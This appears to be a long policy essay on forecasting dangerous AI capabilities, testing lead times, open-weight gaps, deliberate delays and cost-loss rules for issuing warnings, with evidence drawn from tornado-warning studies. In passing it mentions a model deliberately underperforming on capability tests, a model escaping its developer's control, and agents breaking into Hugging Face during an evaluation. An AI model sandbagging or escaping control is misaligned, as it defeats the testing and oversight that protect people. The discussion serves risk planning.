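An institution that takes 12 months to respond will face models that can handle tasks about ten times longer than models could when it began, or about three times longer if it takes six months. Safeguards designed for the model that prompted them may therefore be out of date by the time they are ready.

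Planners can also use the trend to estimate lead time. Suppose they expect a certain kind of attack to become possible once models can do 160 hours of skilled work, roughly a working month. Going from 27 hours to 160 takes 2.6 doublings, or a little over nine months. But 160 hours is a guess, because nobody has established which time horizon corresponds to which danger. If 80 hours is enough, planners have less than six months.

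The doubling time can also change. In March 2025, METR first estimated it at seven months. At that rate, models would have gone from one hour to 27 hours by about December 2027, but they got there 13 months earlier. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in the meantime.

METR's tasks also favour problems whose answers a computer can check, which AI does best because developers can train models on them intensively. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hacking is closer to programming in this respect, since it is easy to check whether an attack worked. The trend is probably a better guide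 to hacking than to biological weapons, where testing an idea takes laboratory work.

Even in hacking, relying on trends can leave too little time to prepare. A hospital might have used the trend to predict when a model like Claude Mythos Preview would arrive, and planned to start preparing six months before then. It would have started in May, a month after Anthropic announced the model.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that AI ability has no scale on which every unit means the same improvement, as a degree does for temperature, so a doubled time horizon need not mean doubled danger. The objection is correct, but it weakens claims about AI progress in general more than it weakens a forecast of when models will pass a particular test.

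### How good the forecasts have been

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

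| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
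| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's. He blames his errors partly on uncertainty. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread percentages. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one sooner than it seems.

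For warning purposes, predicting too late a date is the more harmful error, because protection planned around that date will not be ready in time. Planners could assume an earlier date than the forecasters give, which seems wise after the past 18 months. But the errors in the table all come from one period of acceleration, so they are closer to one mistake than to five. If progress slowed, the same correction would make planners too early. Todd's own forecast for AI revenue may yet prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on economic growth and employment by now.

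Forecasts can also change suddenly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. Until November 2026, its most bullish forecaster gave this a 50% chance before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their minds because of METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which they call "very unexpected".

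METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Progress that took 12 months at the earlier pace could therefore now take four to nine months, a wide range for anyone setting a deadline. Outsiders can do little to narrow it because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. But METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so publishing it would help but would not settle the date.

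### Why training compute is a weak signal

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is an early signal because a developer knows it before the model exists, but it can miss models that advance the frontier. Lawmakers have used it to decide which models to regulate, and California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that figure, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms.

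His colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. The lower threshold would cover more models, but if algorithms keep improving, equally capable models would soon fall below it. For example, if a given ability became six times cheaper to train each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about 15 months of progress.

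OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his example of three successive Claude Sonnet models that had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Loss can also overstate progress. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in what the models can do.

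Compute is still worth reporting because a very large training run is a good reason to schedule tests, though a small run doesn't justify skipping them.

### Testing before release

Testing can give lead time because developers have their models before the public does. Twenty-seven days before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview 105 days before a model of the same class became generally available. The interval may be growing. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November one is well ahead of its best public model. Released models are therefore some months behind the frontier.

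This only helps if the danger begins at release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation that could have warned of the danger.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how dangerous AI systems are over time and how much of that danger tests reveal. Testers can underestimate the danger or notice late that a system has crossed a threshold. In the model, both failures come from uncertainty about how capabilities develop and from competition between developers.

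A simpler calculation shows how the delay builds up. Suppose testers run their tests at fixed intervals, and each round has a probability p of revealing an ability that the model has. On average, a crossing falls halfway between two rounds, and every miss costs another full interval:

Average delay = interval × (1 ÷ p − ½)

| Time between rounds | p = 90% | p = 50% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 months | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
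| 3 months | 1.8 months | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 6 months | 3.7 months | 9 months | 21 months |

If a developer tests every three months and each test has a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous capability, it will detect the capability 4.5 months after it emerges, on average. By then, at METR's doubling time, models can handle tasks more than twice as long as they could when the capability emerged. Testing monthly with the same chance of detection would cut the average delay to 1.5 months, slightly less than testing every three months with a 90% chance.

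That comparison overstates the benefit of frequent testing because it assumes that each round has an independent chance of finding the ability. If testers missed it because they lacked the right tools or prompts, they will probably miss it again next month. They would do better to spend the money on specialists who try to bring out the model's full abilities. The problem is worse if the model deliberately underperforms, because p then approaches zero and the delay has no upper limit.

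Testers can gain time by adding easier tasks that models should master earlier. If a task takes people a quarter as long as the dangerous one, METR's trend suggests that models will manage it two doublings, or 7.2 months, earlier. With a round every three months and a 50% chance that each round detects an ability models already have, testers would notice the easier ability after 4.5 months on average. That is 2.7 months before the dangerous ability arrives. If they tested only for the dangerous ability, they would notice it an average of 4.5 months after it arrived. Even with the easier task, in about one case in five they would notice the easier ability only after models had gained the dangerous one.

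Easier tasks are also cheaper to run often, but they give a warning only if models learn them before harder ones. Models often have uneven abilities, so one might find a new kind of attack without going through the stages a human hacker would. Testers can look for this by checking whether earlier models gained the abilities in the expected order. When progress speeds up, each doubling takes less time, so the same easy task gives less notice.

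### The months before open-weight models catch up

While only a few companies have a dangerous model, they can refuse suspicious requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. They lose that control once an open-weight model reaches the same level, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments cannot contain such abilities for long and should use the buffer to prepare.

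Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in hacking was six to seven months. The hacking figure is the relevant one for a hospital's network, and a planner who used the general figure would think the hospital had about half as long to prepare.

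Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so a gap of six to seven months would put an open-weight model with similar hacking ability between early October and early November. By November 2, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The gap is an average across benchmarks, so such a model may not have existed by then. But if hospitals and open-source maintainers need more than seven months, as these figures suggest, the gap alone does not give them enough time.

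It can also shrink for several reasons:

- Developers can train an open-weight model on the answers of a closed one, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers.
- Researchers publish or leak better methods, and computing gets cheaper.
- Thieves could copy a closed model's weights, which would end the buffer for whoever received them and, if they published the weights, for everyone.
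- When the whole field speeds up, the followers need less time to cover the same distance.

A slowdown by the leading companies also narrows the gap, but it doesn't bring forward the date when anyone can download a model with a given ability. If a leading company reaches the ability six weeks later and open-weight developers reach it on the same date as before, the gap is six weeks shorter. The slowdown reduces the danger from the company's own model but gives hospitals no more time to prepare for open-weight models. They would gain time only if the open-weight developers depend on the leader's methods or outputs and so slow down too.

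### Deliberate delay

Anthropic's chief executive has argued since September that companies should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and it moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

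As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Anthropic has delayed one training run by six weeks while its other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their algorithms and existing models, so the run should benefit from what they have learned when it starts in January.

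Waiting after every new AI model has a larger effect because the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how long this would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One training run, six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
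| 14-day wait after every new model | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 months |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

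These are rough medians from one model, and the AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. The rows for waiting periods are also generous, because they assume that the wait continues throughout the time AI is taking over AI research. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticises the 14-day promise, comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself. Stopping all research for 14 days each time would add only 84 days, and research doesn't stop, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

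The criticism is fair if the aim is to postpone dangerous AI, since none of these measures comes near the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. But the delay before institutions respond also matters. Six weeks of security work could make theft of the model less likely, which would protect the open-weight buffer, a benefit that a count of days leaves out. The 14-day wait also gives testers more time before a new model is used to develop its successors. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review. However, the wait covers only research on making models more capable, so staff could still run a dangerous model for other purposes on the first day.

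### Whether slow adoption gives more time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think society has much longer than these figures suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products as separate stages. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to show that the system is reliable, satisfy regulators, train staff and reorganise its work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to rebuild them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, which would leave time to adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

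There is good evidence that adoption is slow. According to Todd, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than most forecasters had expected but still a small share. Large effects on employment have not appeared, even though models became far more capable than predicted.

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics at the AI Futures Project point out that an AI company can adopt a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without persuading a customer or a regulator. METR's estimate suggests that this is already happening, since it attributes most of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster research does not by itself change how hospitals or power grids work, but a model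 that escapes its developer's control could cause harm without those institutions adopting it.

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. How much time slow adoption gives depends on how many people have to adopt AI before the harm can happen:

| Danger | Who has to adopt AI first | Time gained from slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors in hospitals or power grids, large job losses | Many organisations | Probably years |
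| Cyberattacks | One group of attackers | Little |
| Biological attacks | One group of attackers | Little, though the laboratory work takes time |
| Loss of control during development | The developer | None |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders against cyberattacks can use the same models as attackers. So far attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found. But defenders also have to adopt new tools and fixes. A hospital that takes three years to approve an AI diagnosis tool avoids that tool's mistakes for three years, but if it installs security fixes just as slowly, it will still be exposed long after attackers can download a model that finds the flaws.

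## When a warning is worth issuing

Anyone who wants months of lead time on a dangerous AI capability has to warn on weak evidence, so some warnings will be false alarms. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends mainly on what protection costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of a protective action, L the loss it would prevent, and p the probability of the event. Someone who does nothing loses pL on average. Someone who acts pays C whether or not the event happens. Acting is therefore worthwhile if:

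p > C/L

Suppose hospitals could protect themselves against a new kind of AI-assisted attack for $50 million, and the attack would otherwise cost them $1 billion. The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is 5%, so they should act whenever the probability of an attack is higher than that. Acting on 20 warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right, would cost $1 billion and on average prevent one $1 billion loss. It is therefore worth accepting up to 19 false alarms for every true one.

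L includes only the damage that protection would prevent. If a warning comes so late that the same $50 million prevents only 60% of the damage, L falls to $600 million and the threshold rises to 8.3%.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour. A wolf would kill perhaps three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 10%, so the villagers should tolerate nine false alarms for each wolf, but in the fable they stop coming after two or three.

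### When people stop responding

If only a share q of the recipients act, both the cost and the benefit shrink in proportion:

Gain = q(pL − C)

At a probability of 10%, the hospitals gain $50 million if all of them act and $15 million if 30% do. The gain is positive when the probability is above 5% and negative when it is below, whatever share of the hospitals act. Low compliance therefore raises the threshold only if issuing the warning has a cost of its own. If that cost is $5 million and a fifth of the hospitals act, the threshold rises to 7.5%.

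The threshold also moves if a false alarm today means that fewer people act tomorrow. Roulston and Smith built a simple model of this. Forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common, and they are accurate, so the event follows 30% of the 30% forecasts. Forecasters warn whenever the probability exceeds a threshold t. The share of people who act is also t, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more trust. With c for the cost-loss ratio, the average gain per forecast, as a fraction of L, is:

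Gain = t × [(1 − t²)/2 − c(1 − t)]

The first term in the square brackets is the loss that the warnings could prevent, and the second is the cost of acting on them. The gain is greatest at:

t = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] ÷ 3

For the hospitals, c is 0.05 and the best threshold is 58%.

| Warning threshold | False alarm ratio | Share who act | Average gain per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5% | 5% | $23 million |
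| 30% | 35% | 30% | $126 million |
| 58% | 21% | 58% | $180 million |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | $136 million |

In this model, forecasters should not warn of a 50% chance of a $1 billion loss, because the warning would reduce trust in them too much. If everyone always acted on warnings, forecasters should warn at a 5% chance, and the average gain would be $451 million.

The model assumes that people are very suspicious of warnings. At a threshold of 5%, more than half of the warnings come true, yet only one person in 20 acts. Roulston and Smith also try milder versions, in which the share of people who act is the threshold t raised to a power λ. If λ is 0.2, 55% of people act at a threshold of 5%, and the best threshold is about 31%. Raising the threshold that far increases the gain by only a third. They concede that the real relationship is poorly understood, and studies of actual warnings have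 produced conflicting results on how much false alarms matter.

A high threshold also helps little when confident forecasts are rare. Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which Roulston and Smith think could make sense if the public is quite intolerant of false alarms. But they estimate that for rare events such a threshold lowers the expected cost by less than 5%. AI hazards are probably closer to these rare events. Evaluators can seldom assign a 60% probability to a particular attack, so a developer that waited for that much confidence would hardly ever warn anyone.

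### Lead time against false alarms

Roulston and Smith's model omits lead time, but the earliest warnings are usually also the least reliable. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) weighs a longer lead time against a higher rate of false alarms, given what people remember of earlier alarms. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) restates the model with a smoke alarm. If the alarm is too sensitive, people switch it off, and if it is not sensitive enough, the fire grows too large before anyone acts. Choosing the setting requires estimating how the hazard develops, how many people respond given the alarm's record, and how much they can do in the time they have.

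In an invented example, a developer raises an alarm when a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test. If all defenders acted on the alarm, it would cost them $50 million. An attack would cost $1 billion.

| Score that raises the alarm | Lead time | False alarms per true alarm | Share of defenders who act | Share of the loss they can prevent | Net gain per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 months | 6 | 40% | 90% | $220 million |
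| 40% | 5 months | 2 | 70% | 70% | $385 million |
| 60% | 2 months | 0.5 | 90% | 20% | $113 million |

In the top row, for example, seven alarms would prevent $900 million of losses at a cost of $350 million if defenders always acted. With a 40% response rate, the gain is 40% of the difference, or $220 million. If all defenders always acted, alarms at 20% and 40% would each gain $550 million. The alarm at 40% is better only because people remember false alarms.

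The best setting also depends on how fast defenders work. If they could prevent 75% of the loss in two months, 90% in five and 95% in nine, the alarm at 60% would be the best, with a gain of $608 million. When defenders respond faster, a developer can therefore wait for better evidence and raise fewer false alarms.

People can judge a smoke alarm by its record because they have heard it many times. Warnings about dangerous AI capabilities have no such record yet, so the response to early ones will depend largely on what people already believe about AI and about whoever issues the warnings.

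### What false alarms cost in practice

Sutter and Simmons estimated the value of the time Americans spend under tornado warnings. Between 1996 and 2004, the National Weather Service issued about 3,500 warnings a year. Each covered a whole county, with 98,000 people on average, for 41 minutes, for a total of 234 million person-hours a year. At an average of $12.89 an hour, that time was worth $3.02 billion a year, almost two thirds of the yearly cost of tornadoes and nearly seven times the value they assigned to the deaths.

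That figure counts everyone in a warned county, including people who carried on as usual, so it overstates the cost. *Monetized Weather Radar Network Benefits for Tornado Cost Reduction* (Cho and Kurdzo, 2019) assumes that 40% of people take shelter and values free time at a third of the average wage. It estimates that countywide warnings would cost about $1 billion a year at 2019 prices and population.

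In October 2007, the Weather Service began warning only the area near the storm, which cut the area under warning by 70–75%. Cho and Kurdzo estimate that this saves $732 million a year and leaves a cost of $295 million. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* puts the saving at about $750 million, but Cho and Kurdzo took their response rate from that paper, so the two estimates are not independent.

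Tornado warnings appear to be worth their cost despite many false alarms. Cho and Kurdzo estimate the benefit of the deaths and injuries prevented at $2.2 billion a year, and the net benefit at $1.9 billion. *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov, 2023) puts the net benefit at only $96–140 million. Most of the gap comes from the value placed on an injury, which Ugarov sets at 1% of the value of a life and Cho and Kurdzo set at between 5% and 27%. With Ugarov's value, Cho and Kurdzo's net benefit would fall to about $530 million.

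The 2007 change made warnings much less disruptive by shrinking the areas they covered, without requiring forecasters to be more certain before issuing them. In tests, the smaller areas still covered the people at risk. AI warnings could be narrowed in a similar way. A warning about one type of flaw in one browser creates little work for most hospitals, whereas a warning about "AI-powered hacking" could lead all of them to check every system they own.

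### What an AI false alarm costs

Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for AI, but the main costs are clear:

- **Delayed release.** The developer loses income, and perhaps customers, to competitors. Only what it cannot earn back later counts.
- **Emergency work by defenders.** Engineers who chase a false alarm leave real flaws unrepaired. Some of the work keeps its value, because a hospital that updates its software for an attack that never comes is safer against others.
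- **Lost beneficial use.** Safeguards also block harmless work. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Biologists had by then worked under the stricter rules for about two months.
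- **Lost credibility.** Fewer people may act on the next warning.

Delay, emergency work and lost use cost much the same whether the alarm is true or false, so they belong in C. Lost credibility is a cost only if the alarm is false. If a false alarm reduces the value of future warnings by D, and everyone acts on this one, the rule becomes:

p > (C + D) ÷ (L + D)

With a D of $100 million, the hospitals' threshold rises from 5% to 13.6%. Missed events also reduce trust, as Paté-Cornell points out. If a miss would reduce the value of future warnings by $300 million, the threshold falls to 10.7%, so an agency that considers only the trust lost through false alarms will warn too seldom. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, which simulates public trust in flood warnings, likewise finds that the best threshold balances false alarms against missed events.

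### When nobody knows the probability

The rule requires a probability estimate, and there may be no good one for AI hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says it is unresolved how far developers can rely on capability assessments when making decisions about risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the risks are so hard to estimate that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

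A rough estimate is often enough, because the hospitals only need to know whether the probability is above 5%. Experts who disagree about whether it is 10% or 40% should still agree to act. The difficult case is a range that includes the threshold. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. The average is 11%, so acting for $50 million is better than an expected loss of $110 million. But if a $5 million test could establish which figure is right, testing would be better still:

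| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $110 million |
| Act now | $50 million |
| Test, then act only if the probability is 20% | $40 million |

The test is worthwhile only if its result leaves time to act. If the test takes three months and protecting the hospitals takes another four, they need seven months of lead time.

Uncertainty also leaves room for bias. A developer that estimates 4% instead of 6% avoids an alarm, and outsiders would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates. This is a strong reason to have someone with no stake in the release make the estimate, or at least check it.

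### Catastrophic and irreversible losses

Under the rule, acting is justified at almost any probability if the possible loss is large enough. For a $50 million action that would prevent a $1 trillion loss, the threshold is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. No evaluator can tell that probability from one ten times smaller. Nearly all warnings issued at that threshold would be false alarms, and people would stop listening to them.

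Even a small risk of a very large loss can justify heavy spending. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

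This is an argument for permanent protection more than for frequent warnings. If the risk is above the threshold every day, a daily warning tells people nothing new, and permanent defences would protect them better. Warnings are useful when the probability changes. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Japanese fleet's radio silence was highly informative, but analysts misinterpreted it. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, calculate that the different possible attacks were each relatively unlikely, but the consequences were serious enough that updating the probabilities could have helped decision-makers.

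The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to a loss that can happen only once. A hospital network that applies it to a hundred small alarms will probably benefit overall, but a society cannot make up for a catastrophe it does not survive. It may reasonably spend more than the average loss to avoid one.

Waiting is also more valuable when a decision is irreversible. A developer that postpones an open-weight model can release it next month, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. If next month's tests are likely to settle whether the model is dangerous, a developer that waits loses only a month of benefits, while one that releases now gets the results too late to use them in the decision. The developer should therefore compare immediate release with a short delay, as well as with never releasing the model.

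### When one party pays and another suffers

So far the rule has been applied as if one decision-maker bore all the costs and losses. Suppose instead that the developer would bear $20 million of an alarm's $50 million cost, through a delayed release, and $50 million of the loss from an attack, through lawsuits and lost customers. Hospitals and their patients would bear the other $950 million.

| | Cost of acting | Loss prevented | Threshold |
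|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| The developer alone | $20 million | $50 million | 40% |

At any probability between 5% and 40%, raising the alarm is good for society but bad for the developer. A developer that considered only its own finances would stay silent about a one-in-three chance of a $1 billion loss. If it were liable for $400 million and expected courts to enforce that liability, its threshold would be 5%, the same as everyone else's.

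Public agencies can have the opposite problem. Officials have a reason to warn too often if voters would blame them for a missed attack but not for the operations a hospital cancels over a false alarm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar disagreement over which companies should undergo safety audits, in which some people would rather accept unnecessary audits and others would rather let some dangerous companies go unaudited. Better forecasts would reduce both kinds of error but would not settle who should bear the resulting harm.

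### Why graded warnings help

A yes-or-no warning applies one threshold to everybody. A hospital that can disconnect a spare system with little disruption might sensibly act at a 2% probability, while one that would have to cancel operations might wait for 20%. Roulston and Smith therefore recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and leave the decision to the people who know what acting would involve for them.

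Graded warnings also let an institution start with cheap steps. The table divides the hospitals' $50 million response into three parts, each with its own cost-loss ratio.

| Step | Cost | Further loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call in specialists and find the exposed systems | $1 million | $100 million | 1% |
| Fix the most exposed systems | $10 million | $300 million | 3.3% |
| Disconnect or fix everything else | $39 million | $600 million | 6.5% |

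At a probability of 4%, the hospitals would do nothing under a yes-or-no rule, but with graded steps they would spend $11 million to prevent an average of $16 million in losses. At 20% they would take every step under either system. Grading therefore helps most when the evidence is weak, which is when early warnings have to be issued. A false alarm at 2% costs $1 million instead of $50 million and probably does less damage to trust. The specialists may also find out whether the danger is real.

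Some evidence suggests that people can use graded warnings. Ugarov surveyed over 1,100 Americans about how they would respond to tornado warnings that gave a probability. In the postal survey, 60% said they would take some protective action at a 20% chance of a tornado within ten miles, and the share rose with the probability. Fewer than 5% gave inconsistent answers, such as acting at a low probability but not at a higher one.

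Ugarov estimates that such warnings would be worth $76–139 million a year more than current ones. People would spend more time sheltering or watching the weather, but those who find it disruptive to stop what they are doing would stop only when the risk was high. The estimate may be too high because it relies on what people said they would do and assumes that those who first look for more information would still take shelter in time.

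Graded warnings do not help if people don't know what to do at each level, so each level needs a specific action. Paté-Cornell criticises the US Department of Homeland Security's colour-coded terrorism alerts for not making clear what an alert meant or what people should do about it.

Grading can also cause delay. If the hospitals wait for a probability of 6.5% before starting the most expensive step, they may not have time to finish it. The cheap early steps should therefore include work that shortens the later ones, such as testing updates and hiring contractors. If that work cuts the last step from 120 days to 60, the hospitals can wait 60 days longer for better evidence and still finish on the same day.

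## Whether false alarms weaken later responses

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency of people who have lived through false alarms to ignore the next warning. Whether an agency should hold back uncertain warnings depends partly on how strong this effect is. Estimates of its size vary across studies of real warnings, and some studies find no effect.

### What people did after tornado warnings

The most influential evidence that false alarms weaken later responses comes from deaths and injuries. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. The result held for several ways of choosing the area and the period. But casualties are an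 indirect measure of how people respond. An area where radar detects storms poorly could have both more false alarms and more deaths, even if everyone there took every warning seriously.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 households in 17 counties, within a few weeks of a tornado or tornado warning there, and asked what each household had done. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were 39% lower when a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher (the log odds fell by 0.049 per point). For example, if 50% of the households that either sheltered or did nothing had sheltered in one county, 38% would shelter in a county with a ratio ten points higher.

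Oddly, the respondents did not seem to know how often their warnings were wrong. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although over half of the warnings in most of the counties were false alarms. Their ratings also did not predict whether they took action. People might pick up a sceptical attitude from neighbours or local broadcasters without counting false alarms themselves, but counties with many false alarms might also differ in some other way. With 17 counties, there were at most 17 different false alarm ratios to compare, so the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 804 interviews. Only 11% of the households called took part.

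Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. On average, 87–88% of the tornado warnings in the respondents' counties had been false alarms, but respondents estimated 39%. The actual share of false alarms did not predict whether respondents had acted after an alert. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were people who believed alerts were accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely are more aware of both the false alarms and the danger.

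The published coefficients and standard errors allow a direct comparison. The table shows how the odds of taking any protective action change when a county's false alarm ratio is ten percentage points higher.

| | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

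The ranges barely overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Measurement problems may explain some of it. Lim and colleagues asked about tornadoes that people might have remembered poorly, and calculated each county's ratio from an average of about 13 warnings. One more tornado in a county would have changed its ratio by about eight percentage points, and such noise tends to hide a real effect.

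*Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), the best-known study of hurricane false alarms, looked at how coastal residents of the Carolinas responded to Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which threatened the area two months apart in 1996. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina, so people in South Carolina who left for Bertha had done so unnecessarily. The study found that this experience had little influence on whether they left for Fran.

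### Two experiments with money at stake

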